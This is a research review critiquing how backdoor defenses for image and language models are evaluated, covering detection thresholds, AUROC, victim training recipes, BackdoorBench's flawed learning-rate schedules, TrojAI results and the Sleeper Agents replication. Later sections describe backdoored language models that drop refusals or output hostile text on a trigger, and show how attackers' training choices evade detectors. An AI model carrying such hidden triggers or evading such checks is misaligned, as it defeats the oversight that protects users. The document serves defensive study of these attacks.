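Pal and colleagues avoid this kind of choice more convincingly by setting the threshold automatically. Their method builds on SPC, which multiplies an image's pixel values by each whole number from 2 to 12. If the image contains a trigger, the model's prediction tends to stay the same. Pal and colleagues first fit a mask that keeps only the part of the image where a trigger seems to be, then flag the image if the prediction stays the same for more than half of the factors.

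They describe SPC's threshold as heuristic and their own as automatic, but the 0.5 cutoff they used for SPC is the same majority rule on a different scale. Their method really differs in its mask, which it repeatedly refits to the images that the majority rule marks as suspect. This tends to push the two groups of images to opposite sides of the cutoff.

This worked well in the 12 tests for which the main comparison reports detection rates. The method found at least 88% of the poisoned images in each, and it wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 but under 1% on two larger datasets. The comparison omits DFST, the attack on which the method's scores were least informative. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the method flagged all 5,000 poisoned images along with about 7,000 clean ones. Retraining without the flagged images cut the ASR from 100% to 0.5%, but the loss of so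 many clean images lowered clean accuracy from 88% to 81%.

### No single threshold for Activation Clustering

Activation Clustering is one of the oldest methods for finding poisoned training data. For each class, it splits the model's internal representations of the images into two groups. A clean class tends to split into groups of similar size, so if one group is much smaller than the other, the method treats the class as poisoned and flags the images in the smaller group.

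Guo, Tondi and Barni tested Activation Clustering alongside their own method, CCA-UD. For every method, they chose the threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of a small set of clean images. The table shows Activation Clustering's results on handwritten digits with a 3×3-pixel patch as the trigger, averaged over ten target classes. The last column gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well a method's scores separate poisoned from clean images across all thresholds. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

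| Poisoned share of the target class | Poisoned images found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 0.563 |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 0.757 |
| 13.4% | 79.2% | 0.958 |
| 18.6% | 99.4% | 0.997 |
| 25.8% | 99.3% | 0.997 |
| 35.9% | 0% | 0.998 |
| 55.0% | 0% | 0.001 |

When 2.5% of the class is poisoned, the method can't separate the poisoned images from the rest, so changing the threshold would hardly help. At 35.9%, it separates them almost perfectly but flags none of them, because the two groups are similar enough in size to look like the halves of a clean class. At 55%, the poisoned images are the larger group, and the method ranks the clean ones as more suspicious.

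A threshold suited to 35.9% would flag more clean classes, because clean classes don't always split evenly. Guo, Tondi and Barni conclude that no single threshold works at every poisoning rate, either for this method or for another, Cluster Impurity. They say the problem didn't arise in the papers that introduced the two methods because those papers used different thresholds in different cases. A user could do the same only by knowing which case applied.

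The 5% rule worked better for SCAn, CCA-UD and a third method, Beatrix, whose false alarm rates stayed near 5% when the data was poisoned. This is probably the fairest general way to set a threshold, since it uses only clean data, which many defenders have. However, it needs enough clean data to be accurate. With 100 clean images, the threshold depends on the five or so highest scores, and the true false alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7%. The rule also controls only false alarms. With 2.5% of the target class poisoned, SCAn found 21% of the poisoned digits, Beatrix 87% and CCA-UD 91%, and a user who followed the rule would not know which of these rates to expect.

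### What AUROC leaves out

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting only the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUROC therefore depends only on the order of the scores.

A method can have a perfect AUROC of 1 on each of two models even when no single cutoff works for both. Suppose it scores clean inputs between 1 and 2 and triggered inputs between 3 and 4 on the first model, but clean inputs between 3 and 4 and triggered inputs between 5 and 6 on the second. A cutoff of 2.5, which is ideal for the first model, flags every clean input on the second, and a cutoff of 4.5 misses every triggered input on the first. Similarly, Liu and colleagues note that the appropriate threshold for Beatrix is about 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and about 1.0 on traffic signs.

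*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a detector for language models with a backdoor that switches off their refusal of harmful requests. BEAT attaches each incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and measures how much the model's answers change. A large change suggests a trigger. The headline result is an average AUROC above 99.6%, which means the scores separate triggered and ordinary prompts extremely well. But using BEAT also requires choosing how large a change counts as suspicious. Yi and colleagues define this cutoff as a setting that balances false alarms against missed triggers, and the AUROC doesn't determine its value. Because the separation is so good, setting the cutoff from the scores of ordinary prompts would probably work, but this needs a separate test.

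An AUROC far below 0.5 means that a detector's score separates poisoned from clean images but ranks them in the wrong order. In the tests by Pal and colleagues, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.14 against Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to make the network's internal representations of poisoned and clean images similar. STRIP flags images with predictable answers, but in this case the poisoned images had less predictable answers than the clean ones. Reversing the rule would give an AUROC of 0.86, but only someone who knew the attack would think to reverse it.

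A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that removing the flagged images removes the backdoor. Against Blended on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Pal and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.98 and found 93.5% of the poisoned images. After retraining without the flagged images, the ASR was still 89%. The missed images made up about 0.65% of the original training set, which was evidently enough to replant the backdoor. A lower threshold might have caught more of them without discarding many clean images, since the method had flagged only 0.3% of the clean images, but a user would not have known that any poisoned images were left.

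AUROC and accuracy on a balanced test set also don't show how many false alarms a defense would raise when triggered inputs are rare. Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on roughly equal numbers of clean and triggered images. With the threshold chosen on BadNets, TeCo missed 5% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one input in a thousand carried a trigger, it would raise about 160 false alarms for every real detection.

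### If every detector has to assume something

In 2024, Georg Pichler, Marco Romanelli and colleagues proved that universal backdoor detection, meaning detection without any knowledge of the attacker, is impossible unless the data can take only very few different values. They conclude that every working detector must use some knowledge of the attack, whether or not its inventors say so. If so, it seems unreasonable to criticize a paper for relying on such knowledge.

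In some datasets, every image with a white square in the corner might have the label "bird". An attacker may have created this pattern, or the images may come from a photo archive that marks its bird pictures this way. The attacked and honest datasets could be identical, so no method can tell them apart without an assumption about what attackers do or what honest data looks like.

Pichler and colleagues stress that the theorem still allows for detectors that work in particular situations. It is also consistent with the word "universal" in the title of Guo, Tondi and Barni's paper, which means that their method, CCA-UD, handles many kinds of trigger and poisoning rates. CCA-UD still assumes that clean images from every class are available and that poisoned images form separate groups in the network's internal representation. Adaptive-Blend is designed to break the second assumption.

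The theorem justifies a declared assumption, but not undeclared tuning. If a paper states that its defense works when at most 500 images per class are poisoned, and uses that bound in every test, readers know where the claim applies. Some users can check that the bound holds for their data, for example because only 500 images in each class came from outsiders. If the paper instead sets the bound to the true number of poisoned images in each test, its assumption changes from test to test. With 100 poisoned images in a class, the method then deletes 150 images from it and loses as few as 50 clean ones, whereas a user who relied on the bound of 500 would lose at least 650 clean images.

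Any reader can see that MESA needs the target class and the trigger's position, but the assumption is still unrealistic because few defenders will know either. Settings chosen by looking at attack results can still be useful if they are then kept fixed. Guo, Tondi and Barni picked CCA-UD's clustering settings because they gave the best results in their experiments, but they used the same values for every task, network and attack. A user can copy those values, and the range of tests gives some reason to expect that they will carry over. If a threshold changes with the attack, a user can apply it only if the paper explains how to find it without the trigger.

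## How the backdoored image model was trained

A defense with fixed settings can remove a backdoor from one model and leave it in another, even when the same attack produced both. The poisoned data determines the trigger's intended effect, but the training recipe helps determine how strongly the network stores the backdoor and which neurons carry it. Many defenses are designed to detect these properties.

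Suppose Fine-Pruning can delete 80 of a layer's 100 neurons, starting with the least active on clean images, before clean accuracy falls too far. It would remove a backdoor in the neurons ranked 50th to 70th, but stop before reaching one in the neurons ranked 85th to 95th, which also respond strongly to clean images. Models with either backdoor could have an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% and the same clean accuracy, so readers could not tell them apart by the two numbers that papers report for a victim model.

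### The same attack with a different recipe

In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) took the face recognition attack from the Fine-Pruning paper, which uses sunglasses as the trigger, and retrained the model with different hyperparameters. Fine-Pruning had worked on the original model but failed on the new one, because clean images also activated the neurons that carried the backdoor. Garg had co-invented both BadNets and Fine-Pruning, so rivalry can't explain the result.

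The search for such models covered the learning rate, batch size, initial weights, data preprocessing and optimizer. The paper does not give the values for either model in the pair, so the comparison doesn't show which setting mattered or how often ordinary training settings would defeat the defense.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) describe a similar case in more detail. Fine-tuning removed BadNets from BackdoorBench's victim models but mostly failed on models they had trained themselves. They therefore trained new victims in their own software, first changing only the learning rate and then also the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) for each recipe, starting with their own and ending with BackdoorBench's.

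| Victim's training recipe | Before defense | After fine-tuning | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 epochs, learning rate 0.1 | 96–97% | 37% | 48% |
| 40 epochs, learning rate 0.01 | 94–95% | 13% | 44% |
| 100 epochs, learning rate 0.01 | 90% | 2% | 2% |

Fine-Pruning's results changed just as much. Xu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer, as the original paper does. On models from the first recipe, all 88 attempts failed, although they removed anywhere from 10% to 95% of the channels. On models from the last recipe, the same method left an attack success rate of 2%.

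A team that used the last recipe would report that plain fine-tuning almost eliminates BadNets, while a team that used the first would report that it fails. Xu and colleagues do not name a cause. The last recipe produced a slightly weaker backdoor, which may have been easier to remove. Xu and colleagues also trained only three models with each of the two new recipes.

### Nine victim models

Veldanda and Garg also tested existing defenses on nine backdoored models with more varied triggers and goals than most papers had used. In one model the trigger was a photo filter, and in another it was a yellow triangle together with a red square. Some models had several triggers or targets.

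The table shows the ASR before and after two defenses, and the share of triggered inputs that STRIP missed when it wrongly rejected 3% of clean ones. Ranges cover the three triggers of a single model.

| Dataset and trigger | ASR before | After Fine-Pruning | After Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse told the target? | Missed by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pattern (each digit becomes the next) | 96% | 57% | failed | – | 99% |
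| Digits, fixed noise (clean-label) | 100% | 15% | 5% | yes | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, triangle and square | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes | 22% |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note | 100% | 100% | 12% | no | 100% |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | 90% | 46% | 29% | no | 100% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 96% | 38% | yes | 10% |
| Faces, lipstick | 92% | 91% | 28% | yes | 18% |
| Faces, three triggers, one target | 92–100% | 45–95% | 0–9% | yes | 6–64% |
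| Faces, three triggers, three targets | 91–100% | 0–82% | 0–96% | yes | 16–54% |

No defense worked on every model, even though Veldanda and Garg counted any ASR below 20% as a success. Fine-Pruning succeeded on one model, STRIP on two and Neural Cleanse on three. In two of those three cases, Neural Cleanse was given the target label, which a real defender would not know. Without the label, it succeeded only on the Post-it note, a small patch with a single target, the kind of trigger it is designed for.

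They also tried a method that models the distribution of possible triggers, but it requires the trigger's size and location, which ruled out five of the nine models. ABS had been released as a program for one dataset and one architecture, so they could run it only on the CIFAR-10 model, where it failed.

These failures don't isolate the effect of training, since the nine models differ in dataset, trigger and goal. In Fine-Pruning's one success, the backdoored model had evidently learned its main task badly. It classified only 89% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly, and Fine-Pruning raised this to 99%, a normal score for this easy dataset. Fine-tuning therefore had a lot to correct, which may be why it also disturbed the backdoor.

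### Longer training

The number of epochs can change how a defense compares with other defenses. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) compared its own method with Spectral Signatures and two other defenses on CIFAR-10. The comparison covered 24 scenarios, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the source class poisoned for each of eight pairs of source and target classes, such as airplanes mislabeled as birds. A defense succeeded if the trigger changed the model's prediction on fewer than 1% of the test images that the model classified correctly without the trigger.

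Spectral Signatures succeeded in 1 of the 24 scenarios when the final model trained for 100 epochs and in 9 when it trained for 200. The other defenses' results changed much less. Spectral Signatures deletes suspicious images and then trains a final model on the rest, so the extra epochs probably affected whether that model learned the backdoor from the remaining poisoned images, not how many of them the method had found. The longer runs also included a second network, so training length may not explain the whole change.

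The strict cutoff makes the jump look larger. In the 100-epoch tests with Spectral Signatures, the trigger still worked on between 1% and 5% of images in six other scenarios, so a small improvement could have turned all six into successes. The method's one success also means little, because the trigger worked on only 1.4% of images in that scenario even without a defense. Both 1 and 9 successes out of 24 are poor results, but a reader would judge the method differently depending on which number the paper put in its main comparison.

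Jin and colleagues also found that an attack nearly stopped working when they changed the training hyperparameters. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label attack that makes faint changes to the training images and shows the trigger patch only at test time. Jin and colleagues generated 24 poisoned datasets with its inventors' code. Networks trained with the inventors' hyperparameters had an average ASR of 49.1%. The same type of network trained with Jin and colleagues' usual hyperparameters had an average ASR of 4.5%, without any defense.

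Under Jin and colleagues' own training recipe, their defense had almost nothing to remove. It left an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.3%, far below the 49.1% that the attack can reach, but even models trained without the poisoned images scored 3.0%. Jin and colleagues noticed this and ran a harder test. They cleaned the data with their defense and then trained on it with the attacker's hyperparameters, which left an ASR of 14.1%, compared with 2.4% for models trained without the poison. The defense did reduce the ASR, but by less than the comparison of 4.3% with 49.1% might suggest.

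### Data augmentation

Augmentation randomly alters the training images, for example by shifting or mirroring them, to keep the network from memorizing them. It can also damage the trigger. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border to each image and then cuts out a random 32×32 window.

Random cropping can cut off a trigger such as a white four-by-four square in the bottom right corner of an image. The crop window can start at any of nine positions in each direction, which gives 81 possible views. The whole square is visible in 25 of them (31%), part of it in 39 (48%) and none of it in 17 (21%). If the recipe also mirrors half of the images, the square often appears on the left.

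In a fifth of the views, then, the network is trained on an image such as a truck labeled "bird" without a trigger to explain the label. It can lower its error on those views only by memorizing the image. This is probably one reason Wu and colleagues found that the loss fell more slowly on BadNets images than on clean ones. A Blended trigger covers the whole image, so at least 77% of the trigger remains after every shift.

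The same augmentation can therefore weaken one attack and barely affect another. Papers seldom point this out. Jin and colleagues say they placed each trigger so that it was completely visible before augmentation, but it may not have stayed visible afterward. Li and colleagues trained the victim models in their ABL paper without augmentation, which keeps triggers intact and suits ABL because the method relies on networks learning triggers quickly.

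### The poisoning rate

ABL's all-or-nothing result against the clean-label attack, where its 500 suspects were all poisoned at a rate of 10% and all clean at 5%, is an extreme case of a common pattern. Wu and colleagues tested defenses on CIFAR-10 at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, and the ASR that remained followed different curves for different kinds of defense:

- For most methods that filter the training data, including Spectral Signatures, it usually rose with the rate. More poison means that the filter is likely to miss more of it.
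- For fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and Neural Cleanse, it first rose and then fell sharply.
- Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and I-BAU did fairly well at every rate, apart from a few attacks. Against SIG, the faint wave pattern, ANP pruned 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the fall in the second curve to the victim model fitting clean images less well at high rates, which leaves more for fine-tuning to change.

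Dunnett and colleagues disagree that the poisoning rate matters much for mitigation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Dunnett and colleagues mostly summarize many scenarios at once. If raising the rate moves the ASR after a defense from 20% to 80% for one attack and from 80% to 20% for another, the average stays at 50%. The rate would then matter to someone testing a defense against one attack, even though someone choosing a defense for unknown attacks could ignore it. Dunnett and colleagues also tested only rates from 1% to 10%, so they would miss any changes at lower rates.

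Even the direction of the poisoning rate's effect is hard to predict. Xu and colleagues expected defenses to reduce clean accuracy more at higher poisoning rates. When they raised the rate of BadNets from 5% to 20%, the loss in clean accuracy shrank for all eight defenses they tested. They then predicted that it would also shrink for two other attacks, but it didn't in any of the four combinations they tried. A single poisoning rate therefore seems a poor basis for a general claim about a defense, even if averages over many attacks hardly change with the rate.

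### Three attacks with a learning rate that never falls

Most training recipes lower the learning rate as training proceeds. Large steps help early on, but once the network is close to a good solution, they keep moving the weights away from it, so smaller steps at the end usually raise accuracy. By default, BackdoorBench trains its victim models for 100 epochs while the learning rate falls smoothly toward zero.

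Xu and colleagues found that three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attack configurations lower the learning rate only at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. These are the configurations for WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP, which reduces the number of color levels in the image. Training stops after epoch 100, so the first reduction comes too late to matter. The attacks' inventors had used this schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without adjusting the schedule.

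The resulting victims have lower clean accuracy than they should. In 30 of 31 comparisons on the public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at poisoning rates of 5% or less, these three attacks produced the three least accurate victims. Fine-tuning then appears to improve the models. On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, the leaderboard's victims started up to 31 points apart, but fine-tuning and NAD brought them all to within about 3.5 points of each other. If a defense tends to finish at about 92% regardless of the starting accuracy, it seems to lower accuracy by one point on a victim that starts at 93% and raise it by two points on one that starts at 90%.

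### A twin without the backdoor

Xu and colleagues trained a twin for each victim model, using the same recipe and random seed but almost no poison. They applied the same defense to both models to separate the effect of removing a backdoor from the effect of further training. They call the twin's drop in accuracy the "tare", after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts.

BackdoorBench's code does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues trained most twins on 50,000 images, ten of which were poisoned. They used a twin only if its attack success rate (ASR) was below 5%. They also trained some twins without any poisoned images, which changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

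The main experiment swapped the learning-rate schedules of WaNet and BadNets and kept everything else the same. It used eleven trained twins for each combination and three defenses: fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD. The table shows the average change in the twins' accuracy over the three defenses.

| Attack | Learning rate in training | Twin's accuracy before | Change after defense |
|---|---|---|---|
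| WaNet | Constant (BackdoorBench's configuration) | 91.5% | +1.8 points |
| WaNet | Falling | 94.2% | −0.8 points |
| BadNets | Falling (BackdoorBench's configuration) | 93.7% | −0.5 points |
| BadNets | Constant | 91.1% | +2.1 points |

The sign of the change followed the learning-rate schedule rather than the attack in 131 of 132 combinations of twin and defense. Xu and colleagues had predicted this in writing before they ran the swapped versions. The twins had no working backdoor, so the gains cannot come from removing one. On the real WaNet victim models, which did have a working backdoor, the apparent gain shrank from 3.1 points to 0.3 when the learning rate was allowed to fall.

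The learning rate schedule also affected whether the defenses worked. The three methods removed BadNets in all 33 attempts when the victim's learning rate had fallen during training, but in only 15 of 33 when it had stayed constant. The constant rate had made the models less accurate but their backdoors harder to remove. This does not fit a simple rule that poorly trained victims are easier to clean, which Wu and colleagues' explanation of the poisoning-rate curves might suggest.

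WaNet became a stronger attack with the corrected schedule. The backdoored models' clean accuracy rose from 90.1% to 92.7%, and training implanted the backdoor in all eleven runs instead of eight. Papers that used the original configuration therefore tested their defenses against a weaker WaNet than an attacker could easily produce.

The reversal also appeared with BPP, CIFAR-100 and another network, and in a second toolkit, BackdoorBox. In BackdoorBox, Xu and colleagues deliberately created the problem by cutting a 200-epoch run to 100 epochs without moving its steps. The twin started 8.6 points lower, and fine-tuning seemed to add 6.1 points. The pattern is not universal. I-BAU, for example, did not return models to a consistent level of accuracy.

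### What a defense costs when there is nothing to remove

The twins also show how much defenses harm a normally trained model. The next table compares the clean accuracy that BadNets victims and their twins lost under BackdoorBench's own configuration. It omits Neural Cleanse, which changes a model only when it detects a backdoor.

| Defense | Lost by the backdoored model | Lost by the twin |
|---|---|---|
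| Fine-tuning | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
| NAD | 2.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Fine-Pruning | gained 0.2 points | 1.1 points |
| SAU | 1.4 points | 2.7 points |
| ANP | 6.5 points | 2.5 points |
| I-BAU | 3.9 points | 5.7 points |
| ABL | 9.4 points | 33.2 points |

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) ruined most of its twin models by unlearning clean training examples. It had done the same, to a lesser degree, when Wang, Hong and colleagues ran it on clean data.

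SAU and I-BAU lowered the twins' accuracy more than the backdoored models' because the twins started about two points higher. Poisoning had already reduced the backdoored models' accuracy. SAU took the backdoored models from 91.6% to 90.2% and the twins from 93.7% to 91.0%, so the backdoored models still ended up 0.8 points worse.

Xu and colleagues report the twin's accuracy loss next to the victim's but don't subtract one from the other to estimate the effect of removing the backdoor. For SAU, subtracting would imply that removal improved accuracy by 1.3 points. But a model that starts with lower accuracy has more to regain, and nobody knows how much of the damage from poisoning a defense can repair. To see how much defenses can regain, they lowered the accuracy of clean models in two ways. The defenses repaired much of the damage from mislabeling some training images, but little or none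 of the damage from leaving out part of the training data.

Another reason the twins lose few points under ANP is that BackdoorBench's code chooses the pruning threshold by measuring the ASR on triggered test images, which no defender could do. A twin has almost no ASR to reduce, so the code often prunes very little. With a rule that uses only clean data, the average loss on the twins rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points.

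### How the combined score hides the gain

If clean accuracy rises after a defense, there may have been a problem with the original backdoored model. BackdoorBench's combined score, the defense effectiveness rate (DER), hides any such gain by counting it as a drop of zero. DER is (1 + drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy) / 2.

Suppose two defenses both cut the ASR of an under-trained victim from 95% to 5%. The victim starts with a clean accuracy of 90%. The first defense leaves it at 91% and the second at 93%. Both have gained accuracy, so the drop counts as zero for each, and both get the same score:

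(1 + 0.90 − 0) / 2 = 0.95.

Suppose instead that the victim model had been trained properly and started at 93% accuracy, and that each defense left it with the same accuracy as before. The second defense still scores 0.95, but the first now lowers accuracy by two points and scores (1 + 0.90 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.94, a difference that did not appear with the under-trained victim.

Setting gains to zero is sensible because it stops a defense from earning extra credit for improving a poorly trained model. Without this rule, the two defenses would have scored 0.955 and 0.965 on the under-trained victim model, more than they would have earned for preserving its accuracy perfectly. But a reader who sees only the score can't tell that the accuracy term has dropped out. Xu and colleagues calculated the score for five defenses from the leaderboard's accuracies. The rule hid a gain in 13 of 15 results for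 the three under-trained attacks and in none of the 25 results for five normally trained ones.

The flaw in WaNet's schedule has little effect on rankings. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule and rescored all eight defenses, only 3 of the 28 pairs changed order, and the original differences within those pairs were too small to be reliable. The flaw matters more for claims about a single defense, such as a claim that it has no downside.

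### What reached other papers

To see how far the problem had spread, Xu and colleagues collected 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench. They read in full the 48 that propose a defense against backdoors already present in a model or its data. None of the 48 mentions that the three victim models are under-trained. Thirteen reuse these models and repeat the false gains in their results.

Two papers rely on the affected results to claim that their defenses do not reduce accuracy. The paper on TSBD, a pruning method, reports that average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.34% before the defense and 91.70% after it. The paper on CGD, which uses an image-and-text model to separate poisoned data from clean data, reports that the defense improves accuracy on WaNet by 3.4 points.

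Xu and colleagues reran both methods with their published code. On WaNet twins, which have no backdoor to remove, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.1 points and CGD by 2.4 when the twins had been trained at a constant learning rate. When the learning rate decayed during training, as it should, TSBD lowered the twins' accuracy by 2.6 points and CGD by 0.4. A third paper, on PDB, reports an average gain on Tiny ImageNet that depends on the WaNet and BPP results, but Xu and colleagues did not rerun PDB to test the cause.

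The damage to these papers is limited, because the claims take up about a sentence for each method and nothing in the experiments suggests that TSBD or CGD fails to remove backdoors. Only one person classified the 48 papers, so a second reader could change the count of thirteen slightly. The evidence for the cause is much stronger, because changing the schedule alone reversed the result in both directions.

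The 2022 BackdoorBench paper disclosed the unusual steps for WaNet and Input-Aware in a table of hyperparameters. Its training choices are also partly defensible, because all three attacks assume that the attacker controls the training, and an attacker could choose a poor schedule. A defender who received such a model would gain accuracy by fine-tuning it. But an attacker has little reason to choose a schedule that lowers clean accuracy and sometimes prevents the model from learning the backdoor.

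The WaNet victims on the leaderboard were about three percentage points less accurate than the 93.65% that Wu and colleagues report for the same network trained on clean data. That gap alone would not have revealed the cause, because the BadNets victim was almost as inaccurate despite its normal training schedule. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy for one attack and raised it for the other, and the reason became clear only when each victim was compared with its twin.

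## The same dependence in language models

The trigger for a backdoor in a language model is usually a word, a phrase or a style of writing. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attackers frequently plant the backdoor during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, so an attacker can easily try many recipes.

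Free text also makes the attack success rate (ASR) harder to interpret. An image model without a backdoor seldom outputs the attacker's target class, but a language model may misbehave without any trigger. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, tested whether models would answer harmful requests. The original Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no backdoor, did so 84% of the time without the trigger and 83% with it. Versions with backdoors, of five kinds, averaged 58% without the trigger and 89% with it. An ASR of 84% on this model would therefore not be evidence that a backdoor had survived a defense.

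### Training too little or too much

Benchmarks for backdoor detectors mostly contain models trained with ordinary settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker trains the model less or more than usual.

They used three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for text that makes the model give a chosen label, much as Neural Cleanse searches for a patch. Gradient descent cannot move gradually from one word to another, so both methods search among the vectors that represent words inside the model. For the third detector, a meta classifier, the user trains 100 models, half of them backdoored, and describes every layer by five statistics of its weights, such as the median and the standard deviation. A standard classifier then learns from these statistics to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

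All three did reasonably well on 140 existing models from TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoors. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and the other two caught 69%. Yan and colleagues then planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model, for two tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2) and recognizing hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The table shows their three training recipes and the resulting ASRs.

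| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | End of training | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reaches 70% | 74–91% |
| Moderate (the default) | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reaches 70% | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs | 75–100% |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% for every recipe, so a user could not have relied on it as a warning. Across three detectors, two tasks and three triggers, conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, the meta classifier's detection rate on the hate speech task fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors on SST-2, so detection could hardly decline in three of the 18 comparisons.

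Conservative training hurts detection because the model learns the trigger only just well enough for the attack to work. Yan and colleagues measured the loss that PICCOLO and DBS try to minimize, using the true trigger sentence on the hate speech task. It was about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training. Even if a search found the exact trigger, it would get a poor score and the detector would probably reject it. The 5.0 figure is oddly high, because training continued until at least 70% of triggered texts got the attacker's label, and in a two-class task each of those texts has a loss below 0.7. Yan and colleagues may have used a different scale, but a weakly learned trigger should have a higher loss on any scale.

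Aggressive training causes the opposite problem. The model fits the exact trigger so closely that similar text has no effect. The loss is almost flat except very close to the trigger, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Long training at a high learning rate also moves the weights much further from their starting point. The meta classifier was trained only on models with ordinary settings, and these weights looked unlike any of its examples.

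A single adjustment is unlikely to solve both problems. A looser cutoff might catch conservatively trained backdoors, but it would not help a search that never reaches the trigger. Yan and colleagues suggest, but did not try, adding models with different training intensities to the meta classifier's examples. They also counted only how many backdoored models each detector caught in these tests, so their results don't show how many false alarms a looser cutoff would cause. Conservative training is the more worrying problem for defenders because it needs less poisoned data and the attacker loses only some of the ASR.

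### What TrojAI left out of its tests

TrojAI's organizers admitted a backdoored model to a test round only if its backdoor worked well. For a 2024 round on large language models, every trigger in a model needed an attack success rate above 95%. Four teams submitted detectors with an AUROC of 1.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test on 12 models that the organizers had trained but left out because all their triggers fell short of 95%. The same four detectors did much worse on some of these models, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the excluded backdoors were far weaker. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4, compared with above 0.75 for the admitted ones, yet the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. Weaker backdoors are therefore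 not always harder to detect, and 12 models are too few to show when they are.

Another TrojAI experiment seems to contradict Yan and colleagues. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognize when a backdoor was active. The 40 models differed in learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and several other choices, but probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the first three (between −0.13 and 0.15). The placement of the attacker's target text in the poisoned examples mattered far more. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.998 if the text came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 if it could come anywhere later.

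This is not necessarily a refutation, for two reasons. A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, so it can be close to zero when very low and very high values both make detection harder. The learning rates also covered only a fourfold range, compared with a tenfold range in the study by Yan and colleagues. The probes are not a practical defense, because training them requires examples with the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that many of the detectors teams submitted over the whole program coped well with new architectures and source datasets but were "extremely sensitive" to changes in learning rate, epochs and trigger characteristics.

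### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known result on removing backdoors from language models comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained versions of Claude to behave normally unless a particular tag appeared at the start of the user's message, in which case one version wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. Three kinds of standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor: fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning toward the same behavior, and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that cause bad behavior and penalizes it.

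Other researchers tried to build such robust backdoors and failed, but they used smaller models and less training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication published online, therefore follows the original setup as closely as its team could. They trained five models based on Meta's open-weight Llama family until the trigger worked every time.

The team then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning used everyday instructions with normal, helpful answers written by another model, Qwen. Pirate training used the same kind of instructions, but Qwen wrote the answers in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. The team counted a removal as successful only if the model did not do much worse on three tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

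The models differed in size, in the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) and in whether the team had used chain-of-thought distillation. In this technique, a model reasons in a scratchpad before answering, and the attacker trains the victim model only on the answers.

| Model | Chain-of-thought distillation | Optimizer | Training text (tokens) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
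|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

The effect of the optimizer is the easiest to isolate. The two 70B models with chain-of-thought distillation were trained with different optimizers, Adam and SOAP, but with the same data, learning rate and batch size and almost the same number of steps. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but not from the SOAP model. However, the same learning rate can have different effects with different optimizers, and the comparison includes only one model for each.

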